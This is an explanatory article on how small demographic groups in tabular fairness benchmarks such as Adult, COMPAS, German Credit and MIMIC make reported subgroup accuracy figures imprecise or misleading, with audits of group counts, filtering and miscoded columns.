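# Small demographic groups in tabular benchmark datasets and the reliability of reported subgroup accuracy

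## Subgroup accuracy and the datasets it is computed on

Subgroup accuracy is the share of a demographic group's cases that a predictive model classifies correctly. A subgroup is the set of people in a dataset who share a recorded attribute, such as a race, a sex or an age band. Members of an intersectional group, such as Black women over 60, share two or more attributes. Researchers and developers calculate subgroup accuracy because a single overall figure can hide a model's complete failure on one group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model tested on 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. If it gets every A case right and every B case wrong, its overall accuracy is 90% even though its accuracy on B is zero.

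The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, reporting the model's performance separately for each group, but some groups are very small. In the example, the figure for B is based on ten people, and some groups in the public datasets used in much of this research have only a few dozen rows.

### Rows, splits and four kinds of outcome

A tabular dataset is a file with one row per case, usually a person, and one column per recorded fact. A typical example is the COMPAS file, which the investigative newsroom ProPublica compiled in 2016 to check COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The book chapter *Predicting Crime* reports that the file has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, and 53 columns, including age, sex, race and the tool's score. One column is the label, the outcome to predict, which in this file is whether the person had a new arrest within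 two years. A model predicts the label from some or all of the other columns, called its features. Most labels in this field are yes-or-no, and "positive" means yes, whether the outcome is good or bad. A new arrest and an income over $50,000 are both positive cases.

A flexible model can memorise the rows it trains on, so its accuracy on those rows can overstate how well it predicts new ones. Researchers therefore fit the model to the training rows only, then compare its predictions for the remaining test rows with the recorded labels. Some datasets come with a split; for others, each team draws its own. A random split divides every group in about the same proportion as the whole table. If two thirds of the rows go to training, a group with 60 rows has roughly 40 for training and 20 for testing.

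Each test row then falls into one of four cells, which make up the confusion matrix. A true positive is a positive case that the model marks positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it marks negative. A false positive is a negative case that the model marks positive, and a true negative is a negative case that it marks negative. Here are invented counts for two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
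|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 6 |
| False negatives | 60 | 4 |
| False positives | 70 | 2 |
| True negatives | 630 | 38 |
| All test rows | 1,000 | 50 |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers of both kinds over all rows, which for A is (240 + 630) / 1,000. The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive: 300 of A's 1,000. The true positive rate covers only those 300, of whom the model finds 240. The false positive rate covers only the other 700, of whom the model wrongly flags 70. One identity ties the four measures together:

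accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

The model is slightly more accurate on B than on A, but it misses 40% of B's positive cases and only 20% of A's. B's accuracy is still higher because B has few positive cases to miss. B's true positive rate is also computed on just ten people, so changing one of their predictions moves it by ten percentage points but moves B's accuracy by only two. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), an audit of clinical models, had the same problem. Combining attributes quickly reduced the number of patients with and without the outcome, which reduced the audit's statistical power.

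A real case has the same shape with much larger groups. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a medium or high score counts as a positive prediction. The published counts work out at an accuracy of 64% for Black defendants and 67% for White ones, which is not much of a gap. The false positive rates were 45% and 23%. Among people with no new arrest, in other words, the tool had marked Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often. The true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants, at 72% against 52%. (ProPublica's text gives 63% and 59% for the two groups, but those figures are the share of higher-risk defendants who did have a new arrest.)

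Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. ProPublica's file therefore included too many people with a new arrest, and its base rate was 45.1% instead of the 36.2% that a simple correction gives. The false positive rate hardly changed after the correction, because it is computed only on negative cases and the surplus rows were all positive. Accuracy hardly changed either, but only because COMPAS had similar error rates on positive cases (37%) and negative cases (32%). If those rates had been far apart, accuracy would have changed with the base rate.

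### The datasets that recur

The *Adult* dataset (1996) in the UCI Machine Learning Repository has 48,842 rows, each describing one respondent to a US survey. The task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The race column has five values (White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other) and the sex column has two. The documentation mentions only a "1994 Census database", and the exact source was not identified until 2021, when *Retiring Adult*, by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, traced the rows to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households.

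Ding and colleagues also released a replacement for Adult, a Python package called folktables. It builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Federal law requires them to answer. The five ready-made tasks cover income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. For the whole country in 2018, they range from 620,937 to 2,320,013 rows, and the income task has more than thirty times as many rows as Adult. Users can also load a single state and year, but this again leaves few rows for small groups.

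The COMPAS dataset covers people whom the COMPAS tool scored before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica used it to audit the tool's own scores, whereas most later machine-learning papers train new models on it. For both uses, the label is an imperfect measure of reoffending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues stress in *It's COMPASlicated* that it records re-arrest, not reoffending, and that policing differs from place to place in ways that correlate with race. Some "false positives" may be people who reoffended but were not arrested, and adding more rows would not correct that error.

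MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, holds de-identified patient records from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version, which has 38,597 adult patients from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), extends to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. MIMIC is a set of linked tables, so each research team must build its own single table by choosing which patients to include and which outcome to predict, such as death in hospital. Each row may then represent a stay rather than a person, and if so, a group's row count overstates the number of people in it. Access is free, but researchers must first complete training in human research and sign a data use agreement, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible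 electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023).

### Why these tables became the standard tests

Calculating subgroup accuracy requires a dataset that contains both the label and the demographic attribute. That requirement explains much of Adult's popularity in fairness research. The earliest fairness paper using Adult that Ding and colleagues found dates from 2009, and the dataset was chosen partly because it has columns such as sex and race. Later researchers used Adult so that they could compare their methods with earlier ones, and the main fairness software packages included it as a standard example. By 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 fairness papers.

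In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. They found that Adult was used 118 times, COMPAS 81 times and German Credit, a file of 1,000 bank loans from the 1970s, 35 times, while more than a hundred other datasets were used only once. They credit these three datasets only with coming from real human processes, including protected attributes, and having base rates that differ between groups. They advise scepticism towards sweeping claims about the real world based on these datasets. Adult's task, for example, is to predict who earns over $50,000, which has little obvious social use.

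The choice of datasets also determines which groups researchers study. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) compares fifteen tabular datasets, ranging from 118 to 299,285 rows. Twelve of them list sex or gender as a protected attribute and seven list race. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 36 tabular datasets in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* and found that none recorded religion. Three had a column on disability or health, but no experiment in their sample used it as a protected attribute. Part of the reason is that European privacy law restricts the use of data on religion and health, but Simson and colleagues also blame researchers' habit of studying the attributes that are easiest to get. Published results on subgroup accuracy are therefore mostly about sex, race and age, with almost nothing on whether models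 work for groups such as Muslims or disabled people.

### Learning error and measurement error

A group with few rows in one of these tables can suffer in two ways, which are easy to run together. With few training rows, the model may make more mistakes on the group. That is learning error. With few test rows, the accuracy that the researcher measures may lie far from the accuracy the model would have on the group at large. That is measurement error. (Social scientists also use the term for wrongly recorded data, like the missing arrests in COMPAS, which is a separate problem.)

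Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will die during their stay, and only 30 of its 40,000 training rows belong to patients over 90. The hospital then tests the model on 10,000 new records of patients over 90 and finds that its predictions are correct 70% of the time. With that many test rows, the figure is accurate to within about one percentage point, so the hospital knows that the model is poor for this group.

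A second hospital treats the same kind of patients but has 10,000 people over 90 among its training rows. Its model would be right about 90% of the time on patients of that age. The hospital has only 20 such patients left to test it on. The expected score is 18 out of 20, but the actual score depends on which 20 patients happen to be in the test set. About one such test in eight would give a perfect score, and about as many would give 80% or worse, so the hospital cannot tell from this test that the model has learned the group well.

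In the invented example, the contrast between the hospitals shows that the first model failed because training rows were scarce. In real data, a gap in accuracy may have other causes. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) breaks a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Bias here means the error from using a type of model that cannot capture the real pattern. Variance is the error that arises because the model's predictions depend on which rows from the population were sampled for training.

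Having few training rows for a group affects its error mainly through variance. Chen and colleagues list unequal group sizes, combined with a flexible model, as one source of differences in variance between groups. Bias can also contribute, because training normally minimises the average error over all rows, so a simple model will fit the majority if a small group follows a different pattern. More rows do not reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error on both unless it uses new information about the cases or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, point out that noise and bias are usually hard to estimate directly, since nobody has the best possible classifier to compare with. It is therefore hard to tell which of the three is responsible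 for a group's error.

Measurement error affects good and bad models alike. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, start from the fact that an estimate made only from a group's own labelled cases is imprecise when those cases are few. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, notes that a subgroup with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. Results from a handful of people therefore cannot establish whether a model works for their group.

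In ordinary research the two errors occur together, because the training and test rows come from the same table. A low score for a group with 60 rows may mean that 40 training rows were too few to learn from, that the 20 test rows happened to be hard, or both. Moving rows between the training and test sets reduces one shortage but worsens the other. Holding out a test set guards against a model that has memorised its training data, but not against an unrepresentative sample of 20 people. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) checked the stability of subgroup statistics and found that the split did not reduce the variance due to small samples, and that the test portion of a subgroup was typically even smaller than the training portion.

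## Audits of census, credit and criminal-justice datasets

How much either kind of error matters for a group depends on how many of its members are in the table. Several research teams have checked these numbers in the standard census, credit and criminal-justice tables. They also found that researchers had misinterpreted one column and, in many papers, had removed the small groups before training any model.

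### Adult by race and sex

The Adult file comes with a fixed split into 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. The table shows how the rows divide by the file's five race labels and two sexes. Its column for incomes over $50,000, the positive label, covers only the training rows.

| Group | Whole file | Training part | Over $50,000 in training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,735 | 19,174 | 6,089 | 9,561 |
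| White women | 13,027 | 8,642 | 1,028 | 4,385 |
| Black men | 2,377 | 1,569 | 297 | 808 |
| Black women | 2,308 | 1,555 | 90 | 753 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander men | 1,002 | 693 | 233 | 309 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander women | 517 | 346 | 43 | 171 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo men | 285 | 192 | 24 | 93 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo women | 185 | 119 | 12 | 66 |
| Other men | 251 | 162 | 19 | 89 |
| Other women | 155 | 109 | 6 | 46 |
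| All | 48,842 | 32,561 | 7,841 | 16,281 |

The totals by sex match those in Le Quy and colleagues, and the race totals fit the percentages that Fabris and colleagues give. White men make up 59% of the file, which has only six high-earning women in the "Other" race category for a model to learn from. If the test set has the same base rate, it contains two or three more, and the group's true positive rate depends entirely on them.

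Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, reported that some race-by-gender groups in Adult have fewer than 50 people, and that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. They do not say whether these counts are for the whole file, but the smallest race-by-sex group in the whole file has 155 people, so the first figure can only be true of a test set. Their test set was a random 30% of the rows, which would contain about 46 of those 155. Age explains the groups of one, since people aged 86 to 95 made up 0.1% of that test set, or roughly 15 people across five races.

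Even the full Adult file contains only about 190 people aged 80 or over, based on the percentages in Fabris and colleagues. Three quarters of those aged 60 or over are in their sixties, so a result for "older people" on Adult is mostly a result for people around retirement age who still work.

Researchers often shrink small groups further by deleting rows with missing values, which make up about 7% of the Adult dataset. The cleaned version that Le Quy and colleagues describe has 38,903 White people and 6,319 others, so the deletion removes 7% of the rows for White people and 11% of the rows for everyone else. Other researchers merge small groups. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) combined Amer-Indian-Eskimo with Other because the former had so few entries, which produced a group of 788. An accuracy figure for that group describes a mixture of people who have little in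 common and were combined because of small numbers.

### Tracing Adult to its source

Ding and colleagues traced Adult to the 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey through the documentation for KDD Census-Income, a larger dataset that one of Adult's two creators had helped make. They then had to work out which of the survey's more than 400 variables had become Adult's 15 columns.

Ding and colleagues matched Adult's columns to survey variables one at a time. For each column, they searched the survey's variables by keyword, translated each candidate's codes into Adult's codes by hand, and looked for the survey record nearest to each row of Adult. They accepted a candidate only if every row had an exact match on that variable and all the variables they had already accepted. They found matches for thirteen columns. Country of origin matched in every row only after they recoded Russia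 and Guyana as "unknown". The last column, a survey weight called fnlwgt, had no exact counterpart.

The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, and gives each person's actual income instead of only whether it exceeded $50,000. The extra rows are probably there because one of Adult's inclusion rules used the weight, and Ding and colleagues could not apply that rule without a matching variable.

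According to Fabris and colleagues, the Adult dataset includes only people who were over 16, had an adjusted gross income above $100, worked at least one hour a week and had a survey weight above 1. These rules were meant to remove noisy records, but they also leave out most retired people, full-time homemakers, the unemployed and anyone too ill or disabled to work. A model's accuracy on Adult is therefore no guide to its accuracy on people without jobs.

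The rules may also explain why Adult has two men for each woman. KDD Census-Income, which comes from the 1994 and 1995 surveys and includes all ages, is 48% male in the cleaned version that Le Quy and colleagues describe. Most of the women missing from Adult seem to be wives. Its training part has 13,193 rows with the relationship "husband" and only 1,568 with "wife". Adjusted gross income is a figure from tax returns, and a married couple who file jointly have one return between them. If the survey assigns that income to the husband, his wife fails the $100 test however much she earns. This explanation is a guess, but the data do show a shortage of wives, so "accuracy for women" on Adult is mostly accuracy for women who do not live with a husband.

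The Census Bureau added 2,500 eligible housing units to the March 1994 sample to get more reliable figures on Hispanic people, but Adult dropped the survey's information on Hispanic ethnicity, so nobody can calculate accuracy for them. Adult also dropped the links between rows that belong to members of the same household. A group's rows may therefore carry less independent information than the same number of rows from separate households, much as with repeated hospital stays by one patient.

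### The American Community Survey tasks

The five tasks that Ding and colleagues built as a replacement are so much larger that the problem of small groups nearly disappears at national level. The last column of the table gives the calculated number of rows for a group that makes up one in a thousand people.

| Task | People included | Rows, whole US, 2018 | Rows for a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
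| Income | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,599,229 | 1,599 |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,127,446 | 1,127 |
| Moving house | Between 18 and 35 | 620,937 | 621 |
| Employment | Between 16 and 90 | 2,320,013 | 2,320 |
| Commuting time | Over 16, employed | 1,428,642 | 1,429 |

Adult's smallest race category has 406 people, or 0.83% of the rows. The same share of the income task would be about 13,000 people. The income task's race column also has nine codes, compared with Adult's five. Three of the nine cover American Indians and Alaska Natives, one covers Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and one covers people of two or more races. The tasks on health insurance and moving house have columns for disability, including separate ones for difficulty with hearing, vision and cognition.

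Most of this advantage disappears when a researcher works with one state at a time, as Ding and colleagues did in several experiments. The income task averages about 32,000 rows per state and year, fewer than Adult has, and these are divided among nine race codes. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on the others, both its accuracy and its gap between White and Black people changed unpredictably, so a figure for a small group from pooled national data may be a poor guide to that group in Maine. Because of the tasks' age limits, researchers also cannot use the health-insurance task to study people over 65, or the moving-house task to study anyone past their mid-thirties.

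The size of these tasks is less settled than the table suggests. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) gives 1,664,500 people for the 2018 income task, with the same limits on age, hours and income. This differs from the table's figure by 65,271 rows, which is more than the entire Adult dataset contains. The difference hardly matters for White men, but two papers that report on a small group in what appears to be the same income data may not have used the same people.

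Researchers still use the older datasets alongside the new tasks. Simson and colleagues checked the fairness papers at two large conferences in 2023 and counted 13 uses of Adult, 10 of folktables and 8 of COMPAS.

### COMPAS and its discarded groups

COMPAS has six race categories, and four of them are small.

| Recorded race | Rows | New arrest within two years | Rows after ProPublica's filters |
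|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,696 | 1,901 | 3,175 |
| Caucasian | 2,454 | 966 | 2,103 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 232 | 509 |
| Other | 377 | 133 | 343 |
| Asian | 32 | 9 | 31 |
| Native American | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| All | 7,214 | 3,251 | 6,172 |

The percentages in Fabris and colleagues differ from those in both versions by up to half a percentage point, which is too little to matter. ProPublica's filters remove 14% of the file's rows overall but 39% of its Native Americans (seven of 18). One filter removes people whose arrest or charge date was more than 30 days from the date of their COMPAS score.

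The race categories in COMPAS come from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, whereas those in Adult are respondents' own answers, chosen from a fixed list. COMPAS treats "Hispanic" as a race, so a Black Hispanic defendant is recorded as either Black or Hispanic, but not both. Accuracy for "Black people" is therefore not directly comparable between the two datasets, even when the figures are equal.

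In a 2024 study, Simson and colleagues examined how researchers handle small demographic groups. They took the fairness papers that Fabris and colleagues had collected, kept those that classify people using tabular data, and recorded how each paper used each dataset. This gave 280 paper-dataset combinations from 142 papers and 36 datasets. For each combination, they noted the label, features, protected attributes and preprocessing, and they searched for the code if the paper did not link to it.

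COMPAS was their case study, with 69 papers. Ten of these did not give enough information to work out what the researchers had done with race. Among the other 59:

- 38 deleted some of the groups, most often everyone except Black and White defendants;
- 20 kept all the rows but merged groups, for example into "African-American" and "Other";
- one used the file with all six races.

Simson and colleagues counted eight ways of processing the race column, and 53 of the 59 papers used only two racial groups. Only the paper that used the file unchanged kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

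Merging small groups keeps their members in the dataset, unlike deleting them, but it hides how accurate a model is for each group. If a paper compares 3,696 Black defendants with all other defendants, 70% of the merged group is White and less than 1% is Asian. A model could be wrong about all 32 Asian defendants, and the merged group's accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. The merged figure is no more useful than no figure for assessing accuracy on Asian defendants, and it may be worse if readers take it as reassurance.

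An accuracy figure for 18 people, or for the five or six of them who end up in a test set, is close to worthless, so a careful researcher might leave it out. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups are unstable and that "there is no easy way around this", but they object that few papers describe the choice to exclude these groups and even fewer justify it. They suspect that convenience explains much of the exclusion, because many fairness methods are easier to run and compare with two groups. They would rather papers include small groups in the results with a statement of uncertainty. This seems right for the 637 Hispanic defendants, who are numerous enough for a rough estimate but whom many papers delete along with the 18 Native Americans.

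Two papers from 2025 still analyse only Black and White defendants. *Exploring Equality* excludes the other groups on the ground that they are too small, and limits age to 18 to 40 because most of the rows are in that range. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* follows earlier papers in calling White defendants the majority and Black defendants the minority, although its own table lists 5,133 Black defendants and 3,557 White ones.

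### Attributes that no one can test

Besides the recorded groups affected by deleting rows, Simson and colleagues looked for groups that the files do not record. They took their list of protected attributes from six human-rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African, Arab and European charters, and from US lending law and EU hiring law. They sorted the attributes into seven categories: gender and sexual identity, racial and ethnic origin, socioeconomic status, religion and opinion, family, disability and health, and age.

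All eight legal sources protect religion in some form, but no dataset records it, and researchers left the few columns on disability unused. Researchers also overlook wealth and social background, although the data are often available. They usually treat income or property as the prediction target or an ordinary feature, and rarely test whether the model works equally well for poor people. In the 2023 papers, Simson and colleagues found a few isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion.

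Apart from privacy law, one reason for the lack of disability data is that disability is hard to reduce to a single column. Simson and colleagues also reject using race as a stand-in for religion, even though the two often go together. Discrimination by religion and by ethnicity can add up, and the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White, so a race column would hide many Muslims inside the largest group.

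Missing documentation makes the prediction experiments hard for outsiders to check. Nine per cent gave too little information to identify the protected attributes, and in half the choice of features was unclear or had to be guessed. Simson and colleagues showed in a separate experiment on bank marketing data that these choices can affect results.

### The sex variable in German Credit

The problem in German Credit is a column that researchers used, which combines marital status and sex. According to the original documentation, each value referred to only one sex, for example "single male" or "married or divorced female". Researchers could therefore split the column in two and get 310 women and 690 men.

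The documentation was wrong, and in 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of the dataset and its codes. As Fabris and colleagues explain, one value covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced. Nothing else in the file distinguishes the two groups, so the borrowers' sex cannot be recovered. The 310 borrowers counted as women are the rows with this value, and an unknown number of them are single men.

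Of the 22 papers on German Credit that Simson and colleagues examined, 10 said they had extracted sex or gender from it. The practice continued after the correction. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) illustrates its method on "310 women and 690 men", of whom 109 women and 191 men defaulted. Le Quy and colleagues made the same split in their survey of fairness datasets and reported that 35.2% of women were bad customers, against 27.7% of men. That gap of 7.5 percentage points is between two sets of rows that do not correspond to women and men, so a method that closes it has not made lending fairer to women.

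This error is harder for readers to detect than a small sample, because a miscoded column doesn't produce a wide confidence interval. More rows with the same coding would only have made the wrong figure look more precise.

Age can still be used to define subgroups. Le Quy and colleagues count 190 borrowers aged 25 or under and 810 older ones, with 42.1% of the younger group and 27.2% of the older group marked as bad customers. These percentages don't estimate how often people in either group default, because the bank had already rejected applicants it distrusted, and the sample's compilers included extra bad loans until they made up 30% of it.

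### Other tables, and errors in the audits

Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets, of which only nine appeared in ten or more papers. One of the nine, Communities and Crime, has 1,994 rows that each describe a community, so it can be used to measure accuracy for places where many Black people live, but not for Black individuals. In the survey of fifteen tabular datasets by Le Quy and colleagues, cleaning reduces a file of hospital visits by diabetic patients from 101,766 rows to 45,715, and a file of students at an English distance-learning university from 32,593 to 21,562. A dataset's published size can therefore be more than twice the number of rows available to a model.

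Survey figures also need checking. Le Quy and colleagues reduce race to White and non-White in both census datasets. For KDD Census-Income, they report 239,081 White and 29,239 non-White people in a cleaned file of 284,556. Subtracting the White count from the total leaves 45,475 non-White people, over 50% more than the survey reports. Researchers who plan an experiment around the size of a group should count the rows in the file after their own cleaning and publish the result.

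### Composition and model error

Researchers can use the number of rows for a group to estimate how precisely they could measure a model's accuracy on that group, but they cannot determine the accuracy itself from the row count. Guesses based on group size are often wrong.

Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Its accuracy was 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Both groups are minorities in the dataset, and accuracy was higher for them largely because few of their members earn that much, so "no" is usually the right answer.

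In COMPAS, by contrast, Black defendants are the largest group, at half the file, yet the regression in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) predicted less accurately for them than for others. It was also less accurate for Hispanic defendants, at 82% against 88% for everyone else. The paper concludes that the dataset is less informative about both groups. A shortage of rows might partly explain the gap for Hispanic defendants, but it can hardly explain the gap for Black defendants. Differences in policing, in the base rate or in how well the recorded features predict a new arrest could all produce such a gap, and group sizes alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

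A much larger dataset does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on their reconstruction of Adult and on the much larger 2018 income task. The true positive rate rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for White people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, widening the gap from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The two surveys are 24 years apart and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size. Still, the result is consistent with their argument that part of the error in predicting income is noise.

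An audit of a dataset's composition can identify questions the data cannot answer. Filtered COMPAS has 11 Native American defendants, so a test set of one third would contain about four, too few to show how well any model or fairness method works for Native Americans.

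## Audits of clinical datasets

Hospital databases cover far more people than COMPAS does, but researchers often use them to predict events that happen to few patients, such as death in hospital. A group of several hundred patients may therefore have too few positive cases to reliably estimate a model's true positive rate for that group.

### Group sizes in the main tables

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, by Chen and colleagues, used data from 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. It reports that 70.8% were White, 8.8% Black, 3.4% Hispanic, 2.2% Asian and 14.8% Other, though the counts in its supplement give slightly different percentages. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited a model from a widely used MIMIC-III benchmark and published the composition of the benchmark's cohort and of a similar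 cohort from Stanford's hospitals. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) has figures for eICU, which pools intensive-care records from many US hospitals.

The table shows the number of cases in each group, with deaths in hospital in brackets. The death counts are the group sizes multiplied by the published death rates.

| Group | MIMIC-III, Chen cohort (patients) | MIMIC-III, benchmark (stays) | eICU (cases) | Stanford (stays) |
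|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 (2,463) | 15,043 (1,941) | 23,655 (2,791) | 3,361 (292) |
| Black | 2,327 (254) | 2,016 (185) | 3,402 (327) | 354 (33) |
| Hispanic | 832 (86) | 679 (55) | 1,111 (126) | 1,015 (116) |
| Asian | 583 (83) | 492 (68) | 492 (58) | 883 (105) |
| Other or unknown | 3,761 (692) | 2,909 (544) | 1,659 (196) | 794 (107) |

Chen and colleagues tested their model on a quarter of the patients. That quarter included about 146 Asian patients, of whom about 21 died, so each death the model misses lowers the true positive rate for Asian patients by almost five percentage points.

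None of these cohorts has a separate row for Native Americans. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which analyses MIMIC by race, excludes them because there are too few of them. A larger set of Stanford inpatients in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* includes 502 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of whom about 13 died.

Some of the published counts are doubtful. The eICU figure of 492 Asian cases may be a copying error, because it is identical to the MIMIC-III figure and the smaller eICU groups add up to 361 fewer cases than the paper's total for them. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) labels its data MIMIC-IV, but its total and its counts of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients are identical to those of Chen and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort. It treats each type of hospital admission as a separate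 data source, and its 746 urgent admissions include 17 Black, 16 Hispanic and 12 Asian patients. Each of those groups would include about two deaths at the death rates in the full cohort.

MIMIC-IV itself is larger. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) uses its data on 34,204 White and 4,640 African-American intensive-care patients. Small group size is much less of a problem for sex than for race in all these databases, since women make up about 45% of the cases in both the MIMIC-III benchmark and eICU.

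The Diabetes 130-US Hospitals file covers 101,766 hospital stays by 71,518 people. Its race column has 76,099 rows marked Caucasian, 19,210 African American, 2,037 Hispanic, 641 Asian and 1,506 Other, and is blank in 2,273. Women account for 54,708 rows. The usual positive label is readmission within 30 days, which applies to 11% of rows. If the rate is similar for Asian patients, about 70 of their rows are positive.

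Two disease tables from the UCI repository have fewer than 600 patients each. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, tested the Indian Liver Patient Dataset for sex differences. It has 142 women, 92 of them with liver disease, and 441 men, 324 of them with the disease. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, examined the heart-failure table, which has 105 women, 34 of whom died, and 194 men, 62 of whom died. Neither table records race.

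### How clinical tables lose people

An intensive-care dataset covers only people who came to the hospital and were judged ill enough for intensive care. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) analysed emergency-department records released by the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. About 16% of the emergency patients were Black, 7% Hispanic and 6% Asian. In Chen and colleagues' intensive-care cohort, the shares were 9%, 3% and 2%. Each group's share was therefore roughly half as large in intensive care as in the emergency department, although the comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different years.

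*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* reports intensive-care admission rates of 7.4% for White patients, 5.4% for Asian, 4.3% for Black and 3.7% for Hispanic patients. Age and severity of illness could explain much of the difference. Unequal treatment may also contribute, since earlier research cited in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that emergency departments gave lower priority to Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for low-income people) and those who preferred to speak Spanish.

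Selection can also change which members of a group appear in a dataset. In the Bayesian model, the estimated risk of death at which the hospital admitted patients to intensive care was 6.4% for Asian patients (95% interval 5.5% to 7.3%) and 4.7% for White patients (4.5% to 4.9%). If these estimates are right, the Asian patients in an intensive-care table are unusually sick, and a model's accuracy on them may not carry over to Asian patients in general.

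Data from a single hospital also reflects the demographics of its city. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) compares Black and White patients in MIMIC and at Columbia's hospital in New York. The Black share is 10% in MIMIC and 20% at Columbia. Stanford's cohort is 14% Asian, six times the share in the MIMIC-III benchmark, but has few Black patients. Pooling many hospitals helps most with groups that are rare everywhere. An intensive-care registry for Australia and New Zealand, also used in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, has 38,736 Indigenous patients, of whom 3,064 died.

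Researchers then remove more people. The benchmark keeps 18,094 of the 38,597 adults in MIMIC-III. It drops hospital admissions with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units, stays of 48 hours or less, and stays without usable measurements. Chen and colleagues also set a 48-hour minimum, but they used different criteria otherwise and kept many more patients. Compared with their cohort, the benchmark has 25% fewer Asian patients, 30% fewer White, 32% fewer Hispanic and 36% fewer Black patients. As with Adult and COMPAS, the rules seem to have removed a larger share of some groups than of others, though some of the difference may come from how the two teams coded race.

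*In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* justifies the 48-hour rule on the grounds that short stays have little data and that some patients are in intensive care only because of a local protocol. It acknowledges that the rule could make the cohort less representative. It also notes that some deaths may be missed because patients who switch to comfort care may leave for a hospice, in which case the hospital records them as survivors.

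Rules about missing data can exclude more patients. In *RGX Ensemble Model for Advanced Prediction of Mortality Outcomes in Stroke Patients*, such rules cut a MIMIC-III stroke cohort from 2,513 patients to 590. If 2.3% of the patients were Asian both before and after the cut, that group would shrink from about 58 people to about 14.

#### Patients of unknown race

Many patients have no recorded race, and they are not a random sample. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, race is unknown for 2,186 stays, more than there are for Black patients. According to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, 20.3% of patients with unknown race died, against 12.9% of White patients. Among Stanford's inpatients, the death rate was also higher where race was unknown, at 5.7%, compared with between 2.3% and 2.6% for American Indian, Pacific Islander and "Other" patients.

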